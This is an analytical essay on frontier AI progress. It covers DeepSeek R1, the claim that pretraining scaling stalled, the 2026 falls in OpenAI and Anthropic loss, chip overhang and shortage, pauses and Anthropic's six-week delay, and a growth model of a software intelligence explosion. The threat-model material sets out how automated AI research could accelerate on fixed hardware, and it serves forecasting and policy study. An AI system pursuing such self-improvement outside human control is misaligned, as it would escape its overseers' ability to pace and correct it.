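DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than OpenAI, and pretraining R1's base model, V3, had cost only about $6 million. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, above o1-preview's 135.8 and three points below the full o1. Google released a reasoning model the next day, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February.

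DeepSeek probably had the method working well before the release. Epoch AI notes that V3, released in December 2024, was already trained partly on output from an earlier version of R1. The 6.6-point difference between V3 and R1 therefore understates what the reasoning training added. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing from o1-preview that the approach worked, even without knowing how OpenAI had done it.

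Once DeepSeek published its recipe, other developers could skip most of the search for a working method. Some also skipped most of the reinforcement learning by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones. Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, under 0.01% of its pretraining compute.

DeepSeek took much longer to match the scaled-up version. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with a score of 147.1. DeepSeek's V3.2 came within a point of that in December, and V4-Pro became the first DeepSeek model to pass it in April 2026. The error margins on these scores are several points wide, and chips were not the only difference between the companies. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if a small developer can copy a new method within months but needs much longer to match the results a rich developer gets by adding compute to that method.

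## OpenAI's pretraining from 2023 to 2026 and the claim that scaling had stalled

Reasoning training produced most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, while its base models' pretraining loss hardly changed. Many people concluded that larger pretraining runs would no longer produce much better models. In 2026, that loss fell sharply. The fall could be an example of the sudden software jump that a takeoff would need, or just delayed but ordinary progress.

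### How the claim spread

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

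At a conference in December 2024, Sutskever gave a reason for the claimed stall: computing power was still growing, but the supply of text was not, because "we have but one internet". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was now giving way to an age of research. He expected a model 100 times larger to be different but doubted that it would transform everything, which is a much weaker claim than saying that larger training runs bring nothing.

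OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and chief executive Sam Altman warned that the model would not "crush benchmarks". Five months later, OpenAI stopped offering it to developers. GPT-5 followed in August, after more than two years of anticipation, and many users thought it was a modest improvement. In November 2026, Stanford's AI100 report, part of a long-running study of the field, was still discussing whether scaling had stalled.

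But GPT-5's disappointing results were weak evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training instead.

### Four claims under one name

People who said that scaling had stalled meant at least four different things. The most radical claim was that adding compute no longer lowers the loss. GPT-4.5 was evidence against this, because it was larger than GPT-4o and reached a lower loss (0.876 compared with 0.904). Outsiders did not see those numbers until November 2026.

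A more moderate version of the claim is that the loss keeps falling but the models stop becoming more useful. GPT-4.5's larger training run did produce a better model than GPT-4o. It scored nearly nine points higher on the ECI, which was worth about a year and a half of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5 looked like an example of stalling because it scored well below o3, but only o3 had reasoning training. Few customers wanted to pay GPT-4.5's price when reasoning training offered a larger improvement for less money.

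Sutskever's worry was about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, their experiment with old and new training text, Patel and Han (2026) suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen data, while a large one can use almost any. Large models still need data, though, and nobody is producing another internet's worth of text. Patel and Han know of no particular reason to think that synthetic text will fail to fill the gap.

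Funding could also be the first limit on scaling. A commenter on the 2025 forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected training compute to keep growing at its recent pace until 2026, when individual companies would complete one-gigawatt data-centre campuses, with models trained there appearing through 2027. A five-gigawatt campus would then cost about $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for the buildings, cooling and power supply. The commenter doubted that anyone would build one by 2028, and expected growth to slow for lack of funds.

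A developer could run short of money while its loss was still falling exactly as the scaling law predicts. A record of falling loss therefore refutes only the most radical claim, that loss has stopped falling. It does not show how long the data and the money will last.

### The losses OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published losses for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on one fixed set of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the main values. The table adds the perplexity for each loss and the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

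| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| Model behind new mathematical results | 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The rise from 40% to 47% over three and a half years applies to every token, so its effect compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a loss lower by 0.15 per token makes the correct text e^15, or about three million, times as probable.

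From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, the loss barely changed except for GPT-4.5, but the models clearly became more useful. This is nearly the reverse of the claim that loss falls while usefulness stalls. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model solved 52.9% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1 a month earlier. On a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, judges rated its work as good as or better than a professional's 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 in August.

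OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 drop in loss only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached more than a year before. Later models had much lower losses. By November OpenAI had reached a loss below 0.8, and an unreleased internal model was clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model.

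Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old pace and less than eight months at the new one.

The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR, which published the analysis, now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The estimate is uncertain partly because the early period contains a steep drop followed by a flat stretch. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in little more than a year at most, then by only 0.008 in the two years between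 GPT-4 and o3, excluding GPT-4.5. The pace of 2026 looks dozens of times faster than the flat stretch alone, but fairly normal compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The flat stretch also contains fewer separate pretraining attempts than points. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, probably because OpenAI built them on the same base model or closely related ones. If a company trains no larger base models for two years, its loss will be flat whether or not scaling works. GPT-4.5, the only much larger model OpenAI trained in that period, had a lower loss.

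### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's losses since Claude 1 in 2023. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage explains. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

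The curve ends with three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model has a much lower loss than the models before it, and 机器之心 says its ability score is significantly higher than that of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

Anthropic's record is evidence against the idea that pretraining had reached a limit at every lab in 2024. If the limit came from the amount of text on the internet or from the transformer itself, Anthropic should have reached it at about the same time as OpenAI. Its steady progress suggests that much of OpenAI's stall came from OpenAI's own choices or mistakes.

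Anthropic also had a shorter period when loss barely changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's ability index. GPT-4o and o3 show the same pattern, and Kaplan uses it to argue that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable.

### What could have caused the fall

A new training method would be the most interesting cause for anyone worried about a sudden takeoff. It might have shifted OpenAI's scaling curve or made it steeper. Neither company has described such a method, though neither would have much reason to disclose one. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental pretraining discoveries could come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't regard the gains of 2026 as such a burst.

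OpenAI may simply have trained larger models for longer, which requires enough chips but no new idea. This explanation would matter least for a takeoff on fixed hardware, because OpenAI would have lowered the loss by using more compute along the existing scaling curve.

Anthropic's models are some evidence that progress doesn't come only from larger training runs. According to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took much less compute than the largest runs of 2025, so better software must account for a good deal of their progress. But this statement covers only released models, so it doesn't show how much compute went into the November model, which had a large drop in loss.

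The training data might have changed too. OpenAI measures loss on code, and doubling the share of code in the training text would probably lower that loss, even if the model learned nothing more about medicine or law. Raschka gives the choice of how much code to include as an example of the dull work that still improves pretraining. If extra code was the main reason the loss fell, the loss on other kinds of text should have fallen much less. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the loss on a few other datasets.

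AI systems could also have sped up the research. Coding agents became much more useful around the time of the break, and they could have run more experiments or found bugs that people had missed. The timing is only weak evidence for this, because at least two other things changed at OpenAI in the same months.

### The backlog explanation

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that what outsiders already knew about OpenAI explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it finished a new base model, code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It arrived around March, close to the bend in METR's graph.

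According to gw, OpenAI then did three things in quick succession. It solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research by people that it had been unable to use in a large model, and trained progressively larger models on computing power it had accumulated but not used for pretraining. gw puts the gap between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra at five or six months. By outside estimates, the largest training runs last three to four months, so there was time for one such run, or several that overlapped.

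gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. The criticism is fair. A graph that shows loss falling seven times faster invites readers to think of AI speeding up its own development, and a company recovering from two bad years would produce much the same graph.

The account fits press reports from late 2025 that OpenAI was trying to fix problems in its pretraining, in an effort code-named Shallotpeat. If the account is right, a company without the same backlog should show a smaller break, and Anthropic does.

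Still, OpenAI's failures can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. Brockman had an obvious interest in making a new model sound like the product of long work. And "two years of research" could mean anything from many small refinements to one important discovery, so even if a backlog explains when OpenAI applied its ideas, we still don't know how good any of them were.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly, at a pace set by new research and new chips, because a company can use up a backlog only once. A new method that made the scaling curve steeper would keep helping as runs grew, and help from AI should increase as the models improve. The November internal model continued the fall, but it came too early to show which explanation is right.

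Software can also cause a limited jump when a developer applies a backlog of existing ideas. Nobody has to wait for a discovery, so users see two years of progress in a few months. But the jump cannot exceed what had piled up, and it returns the developer to roughly where steady work would have taken it.

### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The small size matters less for comparing models than it might seem, because every model is tested on the same text, so a few unusually hard files raise all the losses together. The greater risk is that the set is unrepresentative. It may contain the kinds of code that recent models happen to have been trained on most.

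The test set could contain code that OpenAI's models helped to write. Later models might predict such code more easily because they were trained on similar output, and their loss would then fall without a matching improvement in understanding. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how old the code is or who wrote it.

OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old scheme and GPT-4's penalties add up to 910, an average of 0.91. If the new scheme splits the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well would still have a total of 910, but its average would be 0.96, which would make it look worse than GPT-4.

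An uncorrected change in tokens would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the years before 2026 would look too flat and the break too sharp. But it could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, on different test data, which makes it less likely that the faster fall is purely an artifact. But Kaplan warns that a developer can change its loss by altering the training setup or the test format. That would become a serious problem if companies agreed to a limit on loss and had a reason to make their loss look high.

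### Why the ability scores did not jump

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a clear acceleration in early 2026. If base models had begun improving seven times faster, we would expect benchmark scores to have risen faster too.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. Models can use output tokens flexibly on the two indices, so each index combines both kinds of progress in one score.

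The balance between pretraining and longer reasoning could then have shifted while total progress continued at the same pace. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models got better mainly at using long answers. In 2026, more of the gain came from pretraining. A graph of loss would show fast progress only in 2026, while a graph of scores would show the same pace in both periods.

Researchers could test this hypothesis by giving older and newer models the same limit on output tokens and comparing their scores. If the note is right, the scores should show a break in 2026 when every model has to answer almost immediately, but not when output length is unlimited.

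The break in scores that did happen came earlier, and Epoch AI gives a mixed account of it, noting that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of one another. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has since split the ECI record by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025.

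Some people attribute Anthropic's later speedup to coding agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving at Anthropic a year later. On this reading, each company sped up once and whichever was ahead at the time set the frontier, so the frontier did not speed up twice to reach four times its original pace. The data are sparse, so this reading is uncertain, but it shows how easily a change at one company can look like an acceleration of the whole field.

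For the question of a takeoff, the steady benchmark scores matter more than the change in the trend of pretraining losses. Even if progress in pretraining loss did accelerate sevenfold, the best models did not improve noticeably faster on the tests people use. The scores might be missing some progress, though. OpenAI connects a loss of about 0.76 with the start of its groundbreaking results in mathematics, and benchmarks made of problems with known answers would be slow to show an ability to solve open problems.

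### How much compute the fall was worth

A lower loss shows that a model is better at predicting text, but not whether the developer got there with better software or more chips. To compare the two, one can convert the fall into training compute with a simplified scaling law:

L = E + aC^(−α)

C is the training compute, E is the floor, and a and α are constants. Subtracting E from both sides and dividing one model's equation by the other's removes a. The compute needed to go from loss L₁ to loss L₂ then grows by a factor of

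C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Suppose α = 0.05 and the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.8, roughly OpenAI's progress from GPT-5.2 to the autumn of 2026. If the floor is 0.5, the loss above it falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the factor is (4/3)^20, or about 315×. If the floor is 0.3, the loss above it falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the factor is only about 38×. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its test set, and these values are illustrative.

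The table also converts each factor into years of ordinary progress at the illustrative rate used earlier, 12.3× a year. The last column shows the loss OpenAI would have reached by November 2026 if it had improved at that rate without interruption since GPT-4.

| Assumed floor E | Compute factor for 0.9 to 0.8 | Years of ordinary progress | Loss in November 2026 after steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
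| 0.3 | 38× | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 315× | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 3,300× | 3.2 | 0.80 |

With a floor of 0.5, steady progress would have brought OpenAI to about 0.76, the level it reached. The flat years and the fall would then cancel out, with no overall acceleration. With a floor of 0.3, OpenAI would still be behind where steady progress would have put it. With a floor of 0.6, it would be ahead, and a backlog alone would not explain why.

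gw's explanation passes this rough test. Two years of ordinary progress at the same rate come to about 150×, between the first two rows. Of that, software would supply 9× and additional compute about 17×. So even if the whole fall came from a two-year backlog, more than half of it, measured in logarithms, would have needed more chips.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said at GPT-4.5's release that it had used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. That increase alone should have lowered the loss from 0.91 to about 0.865 if the floor is 0.5, or to about 0.844 if the floor is 0.3. The actual loss was higher, at 0.876. Either the run went less well than the scaling law predicts, which would fit gw's account of pretraining trouble, or the floor is nearer 0.6.

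The exponent matters as much as the floor. If α is 0.1 instead of 0.05, each factor shrinks to its square root, so 315× becomes 18× and 38× becomes 6×. Two years of growth in training compute would give a company about an 18× increase without any better software.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. A developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at METR's fitted pace, and in about three years at the old pace. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 by adding compute alone would take about 27 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 530 times as much if it is 0.5. No company can add 530 times as much compute within months, so if the floor is 0.5, getting there that quickly would need large software gains.

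OpenAI has not published the training compute of each model. On the day it published the losses, Raschka said he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP in place of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve of loss against compute as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger runs explain the fall in loss. If they lie well below that curve, the gap is the efficiency gain, and a gap that grows with compute would point to a scale-dependent method. Without OpenAI's figures, estimates of how much computing power it had to spare have to be based on the supply of chips.

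## Unused chips and the growth of computing power

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Running them all takes over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If many of these chips were idle, or doing work their owners were willing to drop, a better training method could cause a jump in AI capabilities without any new chip factories.

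### How fast computing power is growing

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter surged in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. Total capacity can't grow faster than sales for long, so if sales keep growing at this rate, its growth will also slow to about 2.5× a year.

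Some of this growth comes from better chips. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI found that their combined computing power doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes that rate from Stanford's AI Index. It equals 5.3× a year, slightly above Epoch AI's 4–5×. Developers can outpace the growth in supply for a while by using a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power is still outside the leading labs, so they have some room to increase their share. Once that share stops growing, their training compute can grow faster than the chip supply only if training runs take longer.

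A lack of money may stop the industry from building much faster. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and Epoch AI argues that speeding this up would take dramatic economic changes. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

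Even unlimited money would not produce chips immediately. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC's customers still wanted more. Memory, electricity and construction workers are also scarce. The blogger Alderson writes that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects shortages to ease substantially only in 2028, when many new chip factories open.

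### What people mean by a hardware overhang

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about a "computing overhang" in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hardware overhang in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They worried that software might be the last part of human-level AI to be developed. In that case, chips would keep getting cheaper while researchers worked on the software, and whoever developed it could immediately run many copies, or a few very fast ones.

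People now use the term for several situations. In the simplest, suitable chips exist, or factories could easily make them, but nobody has bought them for AI. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) describes a large reserve of this kind before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to designs better suited to AI. Newman compares this to the 1990s, when the web spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

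Newman says that AI computing capacity then grew 1,000-fold in three and a half years, or about 7× a year. That is twice Emberson's rate, which would give about 65-fold growth over the same period, possibly because Newman's count starts close to zero. Either way, the industry took years to use up an enormous reserve, so this growth is a poor precedent for a jump within months.

Chip factories may still be able to shift some production to AI chips. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote their post, AI chips took up only about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so TSMC could have increased AI chip output more than sixfold by displacing phone and computer chips. That share has probably risen since, and phone and computer makers would have to accept fewer chips.

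A better algorithm can also free up chips that are already in use. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, nine tenths of the chips become available for other work. This is the same efficiency gain, so counting it as both a 10× software gain and a 10× hardware overhang would be double counting. The gain also depends on the new method running well on existing chips. These are designed for large matrix multiplications, and a method that relied on very different operations might waste much of their speed.

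The chips that trained a model become available when training ends, and the developer can use them to run copies of the model. Training takes so much more computation than running one copy that the number of copies can be very large.

### How many copies the training chips could run

With N parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6ND operations and running the model about 2N per token. If training lasts T seconds and each copy writes s tokens a second, then

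copies = (6ND / T) / (2N × s) = 3D / (T × s)

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters (N = 10^11) trains on 15 trillion tokens (D = 1.5 × 10^13). Training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.16 × 10^18 operations a second for 90 days. Running one copy at 50 tokens a second takes 10^13 operations a second, so the same chips could run about 115,000 copies. Each would write about 15 times as fast as a person talks, day and night.

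The number of copies that the training chips can run doesn't depend on the model's size, N, which cancels out of the formula. A model twice as large needs twice as many chips to train on the same text in the same time, but each copy also needs twice as much computing power to run. Training on more text raises the number of copies, because the developer needs more chips to finish on time but each copy doesn't need more computing power to run.

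The estimate assumes that chips generate text as efficiently as they train, which they usually don't. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators compensate by using each fetch to serve many copies of the model, but every copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, and long tasks need a lot of it. If the chips train at 40% of their top speed, the example needs about 2,900 H100s, or 40 copies per chip. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an H100 can run only about ten GPT-5-level workers.

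Counting operations may also give the wrong growth rate. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, while raw computing power grew only 2.6×. The number of copies the world could run has therefore risen faster than the figure of 3.3× a year for chips suggests.

115,000 copies of a model also wouldn't necessarily do the work of 115,000 people. Reasoning models need many tokens for each task, and running more copies doesn't help if the model can't do the job. If the model is good enough to do AI research, though, its copies could far outnumber human researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research today.

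This kind of overhang lets a developer put many copies of a model to work on the day training ends. It does not make each copy more capable, and running the copies takes chips away from other uses.

### The shortage of 2026

Newman argued that by May 2026 the overhang had given way to a shortage of computing power. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people at several leading labs feared they had bought too little computing power. Only months earlier, investors had worried that the industry was buying too much.

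The cost of renting a given amount of computing power had been falling by around 30% a year, but Todd reported that it rose 30% in four months, to about $2 an hour for an H100. He was not sure whether this was a blip caused by the popularity of coding agents or the start of a trend.

Chips can sit idle even during a shortage. xAI built Colossus 1, one of the largest AI data centres, in record time and then could not make good use of it. According to Newman, xAI was handing it over to Anthropic. gw's post on OpenAI's pretraining assumes that OpenAI had accumulated computing power without using it for large training runs. Each case involves a single company's problems, and in a shortage, other companies will pay to take over the computing power it can't use.

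Every data centre also has some chips out of use at any moment, such as spares, broken machines and newly delivered racks. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they use their chips. In their example disclosure, 64% of chips go to research that makes models more capable, 19% serve customers and 7% are idle. These invented numbers illustrate how little a busy company would gain by moving more chips to that research. If it stopped serving customers and used every chip for the research, it would have 1.6 times as much computing power for that work, equal to about two months of ordinary progress at the illustrative rate of 12.3× a year.

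### What a new method could still take over

A developer with a much better method would therefore find few idle chips, but could divert busy ones from other uses. A training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 H100s for 90 days if they work at 40% of their top speed. That was about 2% of the world's stock in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

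| Chips used for a 90-day run | H100-equivalents | Training compute | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 1× | – |
| Everything OpenAI has | 1.7 million | 5× | 8 months |
| The whole world's stock, January 2026 | 15 million | 47× | 18 months |

The last row is an upper limit that no company could reach. The chips belong to many owners in many countries, and training works best when chips are close together with very fast connections. Even taking all of them would gain only about a year and a half of ordinary progress. This hardware overhang could add to a takeoff that something else had started, but it looks too small to cause one unless AI is already close to the threshold.

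The shortage makes extra chips more expensive but not unaffordable. At $2 an hour, a million H100s would cost $4.3 billion for 90 days, less than half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Renting that many at once would push the price up, but a developer with a much better model could afford to pay more. Todd points out that office workers in the United States cost around $50 an hour. If a model running on one H100 could do the work of several of them, its developer could outbid almost everyone who now uses the chips for something less valuable. Long contracts would delay the developer's access to those chips, perhaps by months.

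The chip shortage doesn't reduce the gain from a better algorithm. A developer that cuts the compute it needs tenfold gets the benefit on the chips it already has. The shortage also doesn't prevent a company from running copies of a new model on the chips that trained it, but it makes that choice harder to justify, because the company also needs those chips to serve waiting customers and do its next training run.

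### Does pausing training build up an overhang?

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that it would make later progress more sudden. Suppose developers stop their largest training runs for a year while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the pause ends, a developer could skip the intermediate models and train one that is larger by a year's growth. A reader of the AI Impacts blog gave a reason to expect this in AI more than in other technologies. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates while that research stops. Progress in AI may instead be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

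The AI Futures Project, which favours slowing down, accepts much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say that almost every way of slowing AI builds up something:

- A limit on pretraining loss leaves companies free to discover better algorithms that they may not yet use in a large model. Other developers could steal these, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.
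- Moving chips from research to customers leaves chips that a company can move back.
- Making companies wait before they use a new model in research leaves them with a capable model in reserve.

Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before it. Governments could also avoid the jump by lifting the limits gradually or never lifting them. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a limit that also covered research into pretraining algorithms, so that a smaller overhang would build up.

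As with OpenAI's backlog, the jump can't exceed what has piled up. After a one-year pause, AI would probably end up somewhat less capable than without the pause, because researchers would have missed a year of learning from large models and companies would have earned less money to spend on chips. The main risk is that a year of progress might arrive in a few months, without intermediate models for people to learn from. That risk has to be weighed against whatever safety work the pause made possible.

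### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a small test case, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

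The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 94% less than the full six weeks. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic has delayed one training run, but its research continues. In the meantime, researchers can use the chips meant for that run to test new methods on smaller models and improve existing models with reinforcement learning. More chips also keep arriving. If Anthropic's computing power grows 4× a year, as its spending has, it grows about 17% in six weeks, so the January run can be larger or finish sooner than one begun in November.

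Anthropic does lose six weeks of using the new model in its research. A rough calculation, much simpler than the forecasters' model, shows why this might matter so little. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late sets research back by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to study a different policy, in which a company waits before using each new model for AI research. They also found that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But the waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up. In their runs, even a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days, far more than the single six-week delay in pretraining did.

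Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, because a six-week delay can make a company lose its lead over a rival without much changing the date at which dangerous AI arrives. The estimate of two to three days comes from a model whose assumptions may be wrong, and Lifland published it before the delayed run had begun.

The estimate covers only the pretraining delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make models more capable, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This takes people away from research that the delay didn't stop, so it could slow progress more than the delay does. Larsen and Dean expect a much larger effect from limiting the chips used for that research. They roughly estimate that capping that research at 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027,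 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

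## The model of AI research improving itself on fixed hardware

Idle and diverted chips could add at most about a year and a half of ordinary progress, so a sudden takeoff would have to come mainly from software. It might come from a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software. Researchers call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. Whether it would accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

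### The argument

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from the moment when AI can do every task in AI software research, from choosing a question to training the next model. Many copies of this AI then look for better algorithms, and each better algorithm lets the same chips run more copies or smarter copies.

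The effective workforce might start small. If the AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do only the work of a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this thinking time to fall soon afterwards. They guess that with full automation, software efficiency would double every month or two instead of about every six months.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which slows the feedback loop. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Doubling efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

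If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would in theory be infinite. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

### The growth equation

Economists describe this kind of process with the equation

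dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of software, R is research effort and c is a constant. An improvement doubles A if it is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI, so A includes gains in ability as well as efficiency.

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.6, it multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because some researchers duplicate work or wait for each other. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

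Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

While people do the research, g stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β. Software then doubles r = λ/β times for each doubling of research effort, where r is the returns to research.

After automation, the researchers are the software, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R, and absorbing the extra constant into c, gives

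g = c × A^(λ−β)

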